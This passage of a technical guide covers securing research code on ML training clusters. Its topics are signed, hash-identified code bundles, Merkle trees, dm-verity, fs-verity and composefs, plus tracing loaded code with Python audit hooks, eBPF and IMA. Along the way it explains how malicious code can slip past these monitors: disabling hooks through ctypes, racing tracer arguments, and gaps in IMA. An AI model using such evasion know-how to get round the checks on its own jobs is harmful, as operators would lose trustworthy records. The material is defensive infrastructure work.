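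Read-only mounts are most effective at stopping one job from changing code that another job uses. If the data-cleaning job in the earlier example had mounted `/shared/lm/lib` read-only, the kernel would have blocked its edit to `text_utils.py`. Every job that can see the directory should therefore mount it read-only, including low-risk jobs, and none of them must be able to contact the storage server directly. This would be a sensible first change for a cluster that can't yet adopt the other measures, because most jobs only read shared code and researchers would notice little disruption.

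## Signed code bundles identified by their hash

A read-only mount stops a job from changing its code, but it doesn't show that anyone approved that code. Clusters already show this for container images with a signature on a digest. They can do the same for research code if the team delivers it as a separate small package, called a code bundle. The base image keeps the large parts that rarely change, such as Python, PyTorch and the GPU libraries. The bundle contains the team's source and the smaller packages that researchers update often.

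ByteDance already uses a similar method. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) describes training clusters where images are 25 to 40 GB and engineers update some packages too often to rebuild the image each time, so jobs install those packages at startup. To save time, the system compresses the files added by a job's first installation and restores them on every node in later runs. For one large job, these files came to 270 MB. The paper describes no signature on this archive, which contains whatever the first node installed.

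### From source to running job

A signed bundle needs more steps:

1. The submission tool collects the inputs: a full commit hash, a lockfile, the build tools' hashes and the base image's digest.
2. A build service assembles the bundle in a hermetic build, which uses only those inputs and has no other access to the network or the host.
3. The service hashes the finished file tree to get the bundle's digest.
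4. It signs the digest. For sensitive jobs, a reviewer signs too.
5. The submission tool puts the digests of the base image and the bundle in the job specification.
6. The admission check verifies the signatures on both. It also confirms that the bundle's build record names this base image and that the command is the approved starter program.
7. Each node fetches the bundle by digest and mounts it read-only.
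8. The starter, which is in the signed image, launches Python with an import path that contains only the image's packages and the bundle.

With this arrangement, the example job would run the same source on all 64 nodes and after every restart, because nothing looks up `main` after submission.

Step 6 ties the bundle to one base image because compiled packages often need particular library versions. It also stops someone from combining an approved bundle with an old signed image that has a known flaw, such as the vulnerable checkpoint loader in PyTorch 2.9.

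A hermetic build fails if a package's build program tries to download anything undeclared, so an engineer sees the error before any GPUs sit idle.

Hermetic builds can still produce different output from one run to the next, because archives record file times and order, and Python bytecode normally records the source file's modification time. If the team keeps these constant, a second machine can rebuild the bundle and compare digests, which would differ if the build server had inserted code.

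### One changed line in a Merkle tree

The simplest bundle digest is a hash of one archive file. A Merkle tree is instead built by hashing each file, then hashing groups of those hashes, and repeating until a single hash, the root, remains. Git's directory objects form such a tree.

Suppose a bundle has two directories with two files each. To keep the arithmetic short, three-digit numbers stand in for SHA-256 hashes, and this rule combines two of them:

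combine(a, b) = (7a + 13b) mod 1000

| Item | Original | After a one-line edit to `loss.py` |
|---|---|---|
| `src/main.py` | 214 | 214 |
| `src/loss.py` | 360 | 748 |
| `src` | 178 | 222 |
| `deps/einops.py` | 507 | 507 |
| `deps/tokens.py` | 891 | 891 |
| `deps` | 132 | 132 |
| Root | 962 | 270 |

The edit changes the file's hash, the hash of its directory and the root. The `deps` branch stays the same.

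Someone who trusts the root 962 can check `loss.py` without reading the rest of the bundle. They hash the file, combine the result with 214 and then with 132, and compare the final value with 962. Merkle trees therefore suit large packages when a program reads only part of them.

Anyone could forge a match for the toy rule by hand, but nobody knows a feasible way to forge one for SHA-256. A real tree also has to include file names, or an attacker could swap the names of two files without changing any hashes.

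### Image layers, image volumes and archives

| Delivery method | What the nodes receive | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra image layer | A new image made of the old layers plus one | Works with existing admission checks | Someone has to sign a complete image after every edit |
| Kubernetes image volume | A second image, mounted as a directory | The code has its own digest and signature | Older admission software may not check it |
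| PEX file | A zip archive that Python can run | One file, easy to copy | Unpacks packages into a cache that other code may change |
| Squashfs or EROFS archive | A read-only filesystem in one file | The kernel can check it as the job reads it | The cluster needs software on each node to mount it |

An extra image layer is the easiest option to adopt, but its drawback depends on who holds the signing key. If the research team holds it, that team can also change everything below its own layer, unless the admission check compares the lower layers with an approved base. If the platform team holds it, that team has to handle every edit.

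A Kubernetes image volume lets a pod use files from an image other than its container image. The pod specification names that image under `volumes`, and the node mounts its files read-only. The design document, *KEP-4639* (2024), lists the feature as alpha in version 1.31 and stable in version 1.36, which Kubernetes (2026) released on 22 April.

An image volume can be referenced by a tag such as `latest`, which can later point to a different image, so a policy should require a digest. According to the design document, existing admission software also needs to be updated to check images mounted as volumes. Without that update, a cluster that verifies every container image might still accept an unsigned image as a volume. Administrators can test for this by submitting a harmless one. They should also check that the node doesn't add the `noexec` flag to the mount, because it would prevent the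 bundle's compiled packages from loading.

Kubernetes initially reported the digests of container images in a pod's status, but not those of image volumes. *KEP-5365* (2025) adds the image volume digests, as an alpha feature in version 1.36 and on by default in the beta planned for 1.38. On a cluster without this feature, if a job's specification identifies an image volume by tag, the pod's status has no digest to show which code the job received.

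On its first run, a PEX file normally unpacks its packages into a cache in the home directory, and later runs import them from there. A hash of the PEX file doesn't cover that copy, so each job needs a private cache. By default, PEX also ignores packages installed in the base image, so the team has to change that setting or put another copy of PyTorch in the bundle, which would make the bundle several gigabytes.

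Bazel and Nix can build the bundle, and their output can go into any of these formats. Bazel runs build steps in a sandbox with declared files, but its default settings allow network access, so a team that wants hermetic builds has to turn that off. Nix blocks the network for ordinary builds and allows downloads only when the recipe states the expected hash. Both require a team to describe the whole build in the tool's own language, which is a lot of work for a repository that currently needs one `pip install`.

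### Checks on each read

Suppose a node downloads a bundle, confirms its digest and keeps it on the local disk. A job that has escaped its container then edits a file in the stored copy. A later training job runs the edited file, because the node checked the bundle only when it downloaded the bundle. The signed base image has the same weakness on many clusters, since the node verifies the layers as it downloads them and then unpacks them into ordinary files.

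Linux has two features that continue checking the bundle. The first, dm-verity, protects a whole read-only filesystem, such as a squashfs archive. It divides the data into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and builds a Merkle tree of their hashes. A 5 MB bundle has 1,221 data blocks. Their hashes take up 10 more blocks, and the hashes of those 10 fit in a single block at the top. When a program reads part of the bundle from disk, the kernel checks that part against the tree, and the read fails if it doesn't match.

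The Linux kernel documentation page *dm-verity* describes two options that would defeat the purpose of identifying a code bundle by its hash. With `check_at_most_once`, the kernel checks each data block only on its first read, so it misses changes made while the machine is running. With `ignore_corruption`, it logs a bad block but still lets the program read it.

The second feature, fs-verity, builds a hash tree for a single file on an ordinary writable filesystem. The kernel then refuses changes to the file's contents. *fsverity.rst*, Debian's copy of the kernel documentation, says the kernel can also report the file's digest immediately, however large the file is. But fs-verity doesn't cover directories, so someone can still add, remove or replace files, as GNOME Blogs' *Using Composefs in OSTree* points out. The software that mounts the bundle must therefore compare the digest with the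 one in the job specification, not just check that fs-verity is on. So far only local filesystems support fs-verity, which rules out a shared NFS directory.

Both features check data as it moves from disk into memory. If a program reads the same data again while it is still in memory, the kernel doesn't repeat the check. An attacker who controls the kernel can get around either feature.

Composefs extends fs-verity to a directory tree. It puts the names, permissions and expected file digests in a small filesystem image, and keeps the files in a content-addressed store, which looks them up by hash. One digest then covers the whole tree, and two bundles that differ in one file share the rest on disk. According to *sealing with composefs* (2026), the main user of composefs is bootc, a tool for bootable operating system images, so a cluster would probably have to write its own software to mount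 job bundles this way.

### Linking the check to the signature

The team signs the image digest, which comes from the manifest, but the kernel uses a root hash computed from a hash tree over the unpacked filesystem. A signature on the image covers the root hash only if the build service writes that hash into the image's configuration, for which composefs has a label.

containerd, a program that fetches images and runs containers on many clusters, takes a weaker approach. containerd's *EROFS Snapshotter* explains that containerd can build the dm-verity tree on the node after the download and save the root hash in a file beside the layer. This catches a change to the layer alone, but somebody who can replace both files can make them match. In the default `auto` mode, containerd also mounts a layer without any check if the hash file is missing. Administrators should set the mode to `on`, which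 makes the mount fail instead.

containerd has a separate fs-verity feature for the layers it has downloaded. containerd's *Using fs-verity for Content Integrity* says that if the feature can't be enabled, containerd logs a warning and carries on. Nodes that use xfs, the default filesystem in several Linux distributions, can't use it at all. It also protects the stored archives, not the files unpacked from them.

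In a comment thread on LWN, a Linux news site, a critic objected that composefs relies on ordinary software, not the kernel, to identify the right image. In *OCI is an antiquated format, not fit for modern security requirements*, walters (2025) replied that anyone already served well by dm-verity should keep it, and that composefs aims to bring the same protection to OCI images. The objection has some force for a training cluster, because the kernel can check a signature on a dm-verity root hash itself. Compromised software on the node then can't substitute an unsigned bundle, though it could still mount an older signed one.

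### What a small bundle saves

This illustrative calculation assumes that no node has any part of the package yet, that the registry can send 12.5 GB per second in total, and that each node has eight GPUs. It uses a build time of 10 minutes for the image, the top of Kinetic's range, and an assumed 20 seconds for the bundle.

pull time = package size × number of nodes ÷ total bandwidth

| Package | Build | Pull on 64 nodes | Pull on 512 nodes | GPU-hours idle during the 512-node pull |
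|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GB image | 10 minutes | 1 minute 42 seconds | 13 minutes 39 seconds | 932 |
| 270 MB bundle | 20 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 11 seconds | 13 |
| 5 MB bundle | 20 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 |

The 5 MB row is realistic for source code and a few pure Python packages. For bundles with compiled packages, ByteDance's 270 MB is probably a better guide.

The comparison overstates the disadvantage of large images. If the team puts its code in the last layer, nodes that already have the other layers download only that one, which is no bigger than the bundle. Nodes without the base image have to download it either way. Nodes can also start a container before the whole image has arrived. With this method, image loading at ByteDance typically took 20 to 40 seconds.

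Setting up the environment, which includes installing packages, caused the bigger delay there, taking 100 to 300 seconds. Restoring the saved packages shortened this stage by 20 to 50% in Li and colleagues' tests. A signed bundle should save a similar amount of time because it also replaces the installation, and hashing 270 MB takes well under a second on a recent processor core.

These savings add up because large jobs restart often. One job on 4,864 GPUs had 26 full startups in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging. Cutting one minute from each startup would have saved about 2,100 GPU-hours.

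Too many simultaneous requests can delay even a small package. In another job, over 1,000 nodes requested the same package at once. Most installed it in about 6 seconds, but the server began limiting requests and some nodes took up to 90 seconds. A third job, on 252 nodes, failed when the server throttled its downloads. Even a 5 MB bundle therefore needs caches near the nodes, or nodes that pass copies to one another.

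### Named by hash, signed and reviewed

A hash in a package's name may not identify the package's contents, even though people often treat it as a sign of approval. Kinetic's image tags, for example, are hashes of the build inputs, and Nix also normally names its output after the inputs. If a Kinetic dependency file lists `numpy>=2` and somebody deletes the image, a rebuild six months later will have the same name but may contain a different version of NumPy. Someone with permission to overwrite images could also put different contents under that name. Kinetic's documentation calls the environment "frozen", which is true only while nobody replaces the image.

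A hash of the contents is better only if the attacker can't also change the recorded hash. django-ray, a library that runs background tasks for websites on Ray, saves each task's environment settings in a database with their SHA-256 hash and checks the settings against the hash before the task runs. django-ray's *Runtime Environments* acknowledges that someone who can write to the database can replace the settings and recompute the hash. A hash in a job specification has the same weakness if the attacker can submit jobs, so the admission check also needs a signature.

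A signature ties the bundle to a person or a build service, but it doesn't show that the code is safe. For example, after attackers took over LiteLLM's release pipeline, it signed the malicious version 1.107.0 as usual.

The cluster can enforce human review by requiring a second signature from someone other than the author. Because the reviewer reads source files but the job runs a bundle, there must also be evidence that the bundle was built from those files, either a build record from a trusted service or a second build that produces the same digest. The review rarely covers everything in the bundle. A colleague may read the 200 lines that changed in the team's repository but not the 40 packages in the lockfile, so the reviewer's signature should list the parts it covers.

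### Objections from the people who would use it

A bundle of Python source is much easier to build hermetically than a large C++ project, because the build mostly copies files and unpacks wheels that the lockfile already lists. Engineers may fairly object that converting a large C++ project takes too much discipline, since every undeclared tool breaks the build and people under deadline pressure will look for a way around it. Teams can start with Python source and leave compiled packages in the base image.

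Researchers who debug in notebooks have a stronger complaint. They may change a function 50 times in an afternoon, and 20 seconds per build would add about 17 minutes, plus any wait for a reviewer. The cluster can require different signatures for different jobs, so an automatic signature from the build service might be enough for a job with public data, while a job with valuable weights would also need a reviewer's signature. Researchers can still work in live notebooks on machines that have no access to those weights. The rule will annoy people whose bug appears only in the full training run, and they will need a reviewer who can respond quickly.

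GPU software is harder to bundle this way. NVIDIA distributes many of its libraries only as compiled files, so the team can't rebuild them from source. A hermetic build can still use a compiled file as a declared input if its hash is known, but the team has to trust NVIDIA. ByteDance's engineers also choose some package versions based on the GPU, operating system or region, and they don't know these until the job starts. The build service could make a bundle for each combination and list all the digests in the job specification, and the starter would choose among them.

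Some GPU code is in neither the signed container image nor the signed code bundle. Containers normally use driver libraries from the host machine, because these have to match the driver in the host's kernel. The team that manages the machines has to verify these libraries separately.

Signing a bundle doesn't stop approved code from bringing in more code. A reviewed program may load a model with `trust_remote_code=True`, unpickle a checkpoint or pass text to Python's `eval`. Reviewers can search the bundle's fixed set of files for such calls, and blocking outbound traffic makes undeclared downloads fail. Neither measure helps when the job is meant to run new code, for example when a model in training writes programs and the job executes them to score the results. Those programs should run in a separate sandbox without the training job's credentials.

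## Recording which code a run executed

Suppose the example team discovers that somebody altered `text_utils.py` in its shared directory, and the team has a copy of the altered file. About 40 jobs a day use the directory. An investigator has to find out which of last month's 1,200 runs executed this version of the file.

The usual records don't help much. Every run had the same image digest, and the file was never in the image. The commit hash covers the team's repository but not the shared directory. It may not identify the repository's code either, because a restarted job can clone a newer commit. The attacker could also have faked the file's modification time.

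The investigator needs a record of each piece of code a run loaded, with its hash and the run, node, process and time. The easiest tools to set up work inside the training program, where malicious code can tamper with them. Tools in the kernel are harder to tamper with but show less of what Python does.

### Experiment trackers

Researchers use experiment trackers, such as Weights & Biases, to compare runs. The training program imports the tracker's library, which typically records settings, results, package versions and the Git commit. Some trackers also save a patch with the researcher's uncommitted changes, so a colleague can usually reconstruct the team's own code.

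A patch made with `git diff` leaves out files nobody has added to Git, such as a module the researcher has just created. On a Ray worker, the tracker may find no commit, because Ray doesn't upload the `.git` directory. Other tools record different information. For example, *yProv4ML* (2025) describes a library that builds a graph of how a run produced its results, and the paper's example plots training loss, CPU use and energy.

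*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) points out that trackers typically provide only unauthenticated metadata. A tracker's library runs in the training process and has a key for the tracker's server, so malicious code in that process can report a false commit.

### Hashing the loaded modules

Python keeps a list of loaded modules in `sys.modules`. A short function can go through the list, find each module's file and hash it. Hashing 3,000 modules averaging 20 KB each, or 60 MB in total, takes well under a second. The result would show, for instance, that `einops` came from a colleague's notes and not from the installed library.

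If the function runs at the start of a job, it misses later imports. If it runs at the end of a ten-day job, it hashes the files as they are on day ten, and somebody may have edited or restored them since Python loaded them. The function should also hash the bytecode files, which may not match the source.

The list from `sys.modules` includes compiled Python modules but not the native libraries they load. On Linux, `/proc/self/maps` covers most of those libraries by listing the files mapped into the process. Neither list includes GPU kernels or text passed to `exec`. Each process has its own lists, so all 512 workers and their data loaders have to report separately. A malicious module can also remove itself from `sys.modules` or change its recorded path.

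### Python's audit hooks

Dower (2018), in *PEP 578*, proposed a better source of evidence, which Python has had since version 3.8. An audit hook is a function that Python calls when a program does something a security team may want to know about. Python's *Audit events table* lists the events. Several are relevant here:

| Event | What causes it | What the log would contain |
|---|---|---|
| `import` | An import, before Python has found the file | The name `text_utils`, but not necessarily the file's path |
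| `compile` | Python compiles source code | The source, including text passed to `exec` or `eval` |
| `code.__new__` | A program creates a bytecode object directly | The bytecode of a function sent from a notebook |
| `pickle.find_class` | A pickle names a class or function | `os` and `system`, for the earlier greeting example |
| `ctypes.dlopen` | A program loads a native library through Python's `ctypes` module | The library's name or path |
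| `cpython.run_command` | Somebody runs `python -c` | The program text |

Dower also proposed the `open_code` hook, which controls how Python opens files to run as code. The hook can read a file into memory, hash it and give Python those same bytes, so nobody can replace the file between hashing and execution. It can also refuse the file if its hash isn't in the approved manifest. It doesn't cover pickles or text passed to `exec`, so a team needs both kinds of hook.

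A program written in C has to install the `open_code` hook. The signed image can include a small C program that installs both hooks and then starts Python, so that logging begins before any startup hooks run. If the job starts an ordinary copy of Python as a child process, that process has no hooks, so the image should contain only the version of Python that installs them.

In benchmarks with no hook attached, most programs ran within 5% of their previous speed. Dower didn't measure the slowdown with hooks attached, which depends on what the hooks do. For example, Python raises an event for every file it opens, so a hook that logged all of them would slow down a data loader that reads millions of small images.

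Python has no function for removing an audit hook, but native code in the same process can overwrite the hook in memory. Dower says the design isn't a sandbox and argues that detecting an intrusion matters more than blocking it early. An attacker who uses `ctypes` to disable the hook triggers a `ctypes` event before the hook is disabled, which is useful evidence if the log has already left the process.

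### Kernel tracing with eBPF

eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the Linux kernel, which first checks that they will finish and won't corrupt its memory. A monitoring agent outside the container can use them to record each file that a process opens, maps or starts. This covers shell scripts, native libraries and child processes without any change to the training program.

When Python opens `text_utils.py`, the kernel can't distinguish running the file from copying it. The file event also normally contains the path but not the hash, so it doesn't show which version the process read. Code built in memory causes no file event. If a job loads a GPU kernel from a cache, the agent can record the file's name but not what the GPU runs.

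The agent's reliability depends on where it attaches its programs. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) explains that a malicious process can change a system call's arguments after the tracer reads them and before the kernel uses them. The log then contains a harmless file name instead of the one the kernel used. In Linux 6.14, 282 of 407 system calls (69%) take arguments that allow this. Programs attached to the kernel's security checks are less vulnerable because they read the arguments after the kernel has copied them.

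Attaching to a security check also adds fairly little CPU time. When Houssel and colleagues recorded one kind of event this way, CPU time rose by 0.89% in a network test, 1.13% in a test that started 50,000 processes, and 7.27% in a test that created 50,000 files. A training job that reads a few large files would probably be near the low end.

Full monitoring systems add more overhead and often lose events. eAudit, which traces 81 system calls, added 12% overhead in the file test and lost no events. CamFlow added 45% and, like the three other systems that build a graph of events, lost over 90% of events in most tests. These were stress tests, but an investigator should still not clear a run just because the file is missing from its log. If a system loses 95% of events at random and a single-node run loads the file once, the log has a 5% chance of recording it. If the run loads the file once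 on each of 64 nodes, the chance of recording at least one load is 96%, or less if the nodes lose events at the same busy moments.

Of the 13 tools that Houssel and colleagues compared, only Tracee and Tetragon record events such as a Kubernetes pod starting or ending. These events help match a file to a run.

### Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), part of the Linux kernel, logs the hashes of files that processes use. It can protect the log with a TPM, a security chip in the machine. For each log entry, the kernel updates a value in the chip:

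new value = hash(old value, hash of log entry)

According to *IMA and EVM Concepts*, the chip can sign this value, and an independent verifier uses the signature to check the log. The verifier recomputes the value from the log entries. If an attacker has deleted the entry for `text_utils.py`, the recomputed value doesn't match the signed one.

*IMA Policy* describes a built-in policy, `tcb`, that logs programs as they start, files that a process maps as executable code, and files that root reads. A training job that doesn't run as root could therefore import `text_utils.py` without causing a log entry. The rule syntax in *ima policy* lets an administrator cover another user's reads:

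```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ uid=2001
```

By itself, this rule would make the kernel hash every dataset and checkpoint the job reads, so it needs another condition that limits it to the filesystem containing the code. *IMA Policy* advises against logging files that change often, partly because the TPM is slow. An entry can take 300 bytes, so 100,000 entries can take about 30 MB per machine.

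IMA has some gaps that matter in this investigation:

- It doesn't hash an unchanged file again. If Monday's and Tuesday's runs load the same altered module on one machine, the log may contain only Monday's entry. The investigator then needs eBPF events or the scheduler's records to find Tuesday's run.
- The `tcb` policy skips in-memory filesystems, so a library in `/dev/shm` leaves no entry.
- If one process has a file open for reading while another has it open for writing, the kernel records a hash of all zeros, according to *IMA Event Log*. This could happen often in a shared directory that people edit all day.
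- On network storage, another machine can change a file after the kernel has hashed it.

Keylime, an open-source project, collects IMA logs and compares them with a list of approved hashes. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports that Keylime detected an unlisted script in under a second, and that the whole process of cutting the server off from the others took about three seconds. On a training cluster, a false alarm that triggered this response could stop a 64-node run. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments in which unexpected operating system updates caused false alarms. The same experiments found five ways to evade detection.

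Researchers have extended IMA to support containers and cover more text files, but *PDRIMA* (2025) notes that all of these versions still depend on an uncompromised kernel.

| Source | Code built in memory | Native libraries | GPU kernels | Child processes | Who can falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment tracker | No | Package versions at most | No | Usually not | Code in the training process; anyone with the tracker's key |
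| Module hashes | No | Python's own compiled modules | No | Only if each one reports | Code in the same process |
| Audit hooks | Python source and bytecode | Some names, no contents | No | Only if they start with the hooks | Native code in the same process |
| eBPF agent | No | File names | Names of cached files | Yes | Anyone with root on the node |
| IMA with a TPM | No | Hashes | Hashes of cached files, with a suitable rule | Yes | Anyone who controls the kernel, for later entries |

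None of these sources records a GPU kernel that the job compiles and runs without saving it. If each job has a private compilation cache, the cluster can hash the cached files when the job ends, although malicious code may have changed them by then.

### Sending events out of the container

Once malicious code runs in the training process, it can alter any log that process can write. The job should therefore send each event out before the code in question runs:

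1. Python asks the `open_code` hook for `text_utils.py`.
2. The hook reads the file, hashes it and sends the hash to a collector, a program on the node outside the container.
3. The collector adds the time, a sequence number and the pod's identity, which it gets from the kernel and not from the job. It stores the event where no job can change it.
4. The collector confirms, and the hook gives the file's contents to Python.

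If each confirmation takes 0.2 milliseconds, 3,000 files add 0.6 seconds to the start of a process.

The altered module can suppress later events or send false ones, but it can't delete the event that recorded its own loading. The investigator can rely on a process's events up to and including the loading of the first malicious file, and should doubt the rest. Events from an eBPF agent remain useful after that point unless the attacker has also gained root on the node.

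The collector also has to notice missing reports. The example job has 512 workers, so if only 511 send events, its record is incomplete.

### Comparing a run with the approved manifest

After a run, a program can compare the observed hashes with those in the approved manifest. This table shows invented results for the example job, with each hash cut to four digits:

| Code | Approved hash | Observed hash | Result |
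|---|---|---|---|
| `main.py` | `8c1f` | `8c1f` on all nodes | Match |
| Triton launcher in the job's private cache | None | `3b62` | Expected, because the job compiles its own launchers |
| NVIDIA driver library | None | `a40e` | Expected, because it is on the platform team's list for this machine |
| `loader.py` | `51d0` | `51d0` on 63 nodes, `e97a` on node 37 | Unexplained |
| 41 lines of text passed to `exec` | None | `06bb` | Unexplained |
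| `/shared/lm/lib/text_utils.py` | None | `d7c5` | Forbidden, because this job may not load shared code |

A difference counts as expected only if somebody wrote a rule for it before the run. Otherwise, people will be tempted to explain away any difference they find.

The investigator can resolve some of the unexplained differences. The hash `e97a` might match `loader.py` in a later commit, which would mean that node 37 cloned `main` after the other nodes did. In that case the file is probably harmless, but nobody approved it for this run. The text passed to `exec` may come from Python's own `dataclasses` module, which generates functions this way. A clean test run will produce many such events, and the team can add their hashes to the expected list.

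The investigator searches all 1,200 run records for the full hash that begins with `d7c5`. Suppose 796 runs loaded the file, 360 have complete records that don't list it, and 44 have incomplete records. The team should treat those 44 as affected too, so it has 840 runs to investigate. Without the records, it would have to investigate all 1,200.

### Research systems for recording training runs

Atlas, a prototype from Intel, runs a recorder in a sidecar to hash the job's inputs and outputs and track its settings. The job runs in a virtual machine that the processor isolates from the rest of the host, and the processor attests to the software that started there. Atlas sends the signed records to an append-only log. Spoczynski and colleagues measured a training overhead of under 8% in preliminary tests on two language models. The processor's guarantee did not fully cover GPUs, which do most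 of the training on a large cluster.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that creates the record itself. The platform hashes the data, model and results, notes the container image, and signs everything with its own key. Producing a record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. But the platform accepts only a few built-in training procedures, because users' own code could falsify the record. This restriction rules out the example job and most research.

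Tracking training data takes much longer than tracking code. *ProvQML* (2026) describes a system that records how training data contributed to a model's parameters. On one small model, this took 273 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for the training alone.

### Attaching the record to the weights

A run record is easy to lose if it stays in the cluster's logs while the weights move elsewhere. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a signed statement containing the digest of the weights and facts about the run, such as its commit, lockfiles, image digest and a checksum of its logs. A check before deployment would then allow the weights, block them or hold them for review. This is a position paper, and the tests it describes are still plans.

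For the example job, a signing service outside the container could do this after training:

1. It hashes the finished weights.
2. It collects the digests of the base image, the code bundle and the starting checkpoint from the cluster's records.
3. It adds the digest of the full event log, the list of unexplained differences and any gaps.
4. It signs all of this together with the hash of the weights.

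Recording the starting checkpoint lets an investigator trace a problem forward to later runs. If one of the 840 affected runs produced a checkpoint and three later runs started from it, the team can find all three, even if those runs never loaded `text_utils.py`. Atlas does something similar by putting the hash of each input's record into the output's record.

The signature doesn't prove that the recorded code produced the weights, because malicious code could have changed them just before the job saved them. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a way to check the computation itself. The researcher wraps the training step in a library that sends a proof to an outside verifier as the job runs. Until such methods are practical for large runs, the team should not use weights from a run with forbidden code, even if their signature is valid.
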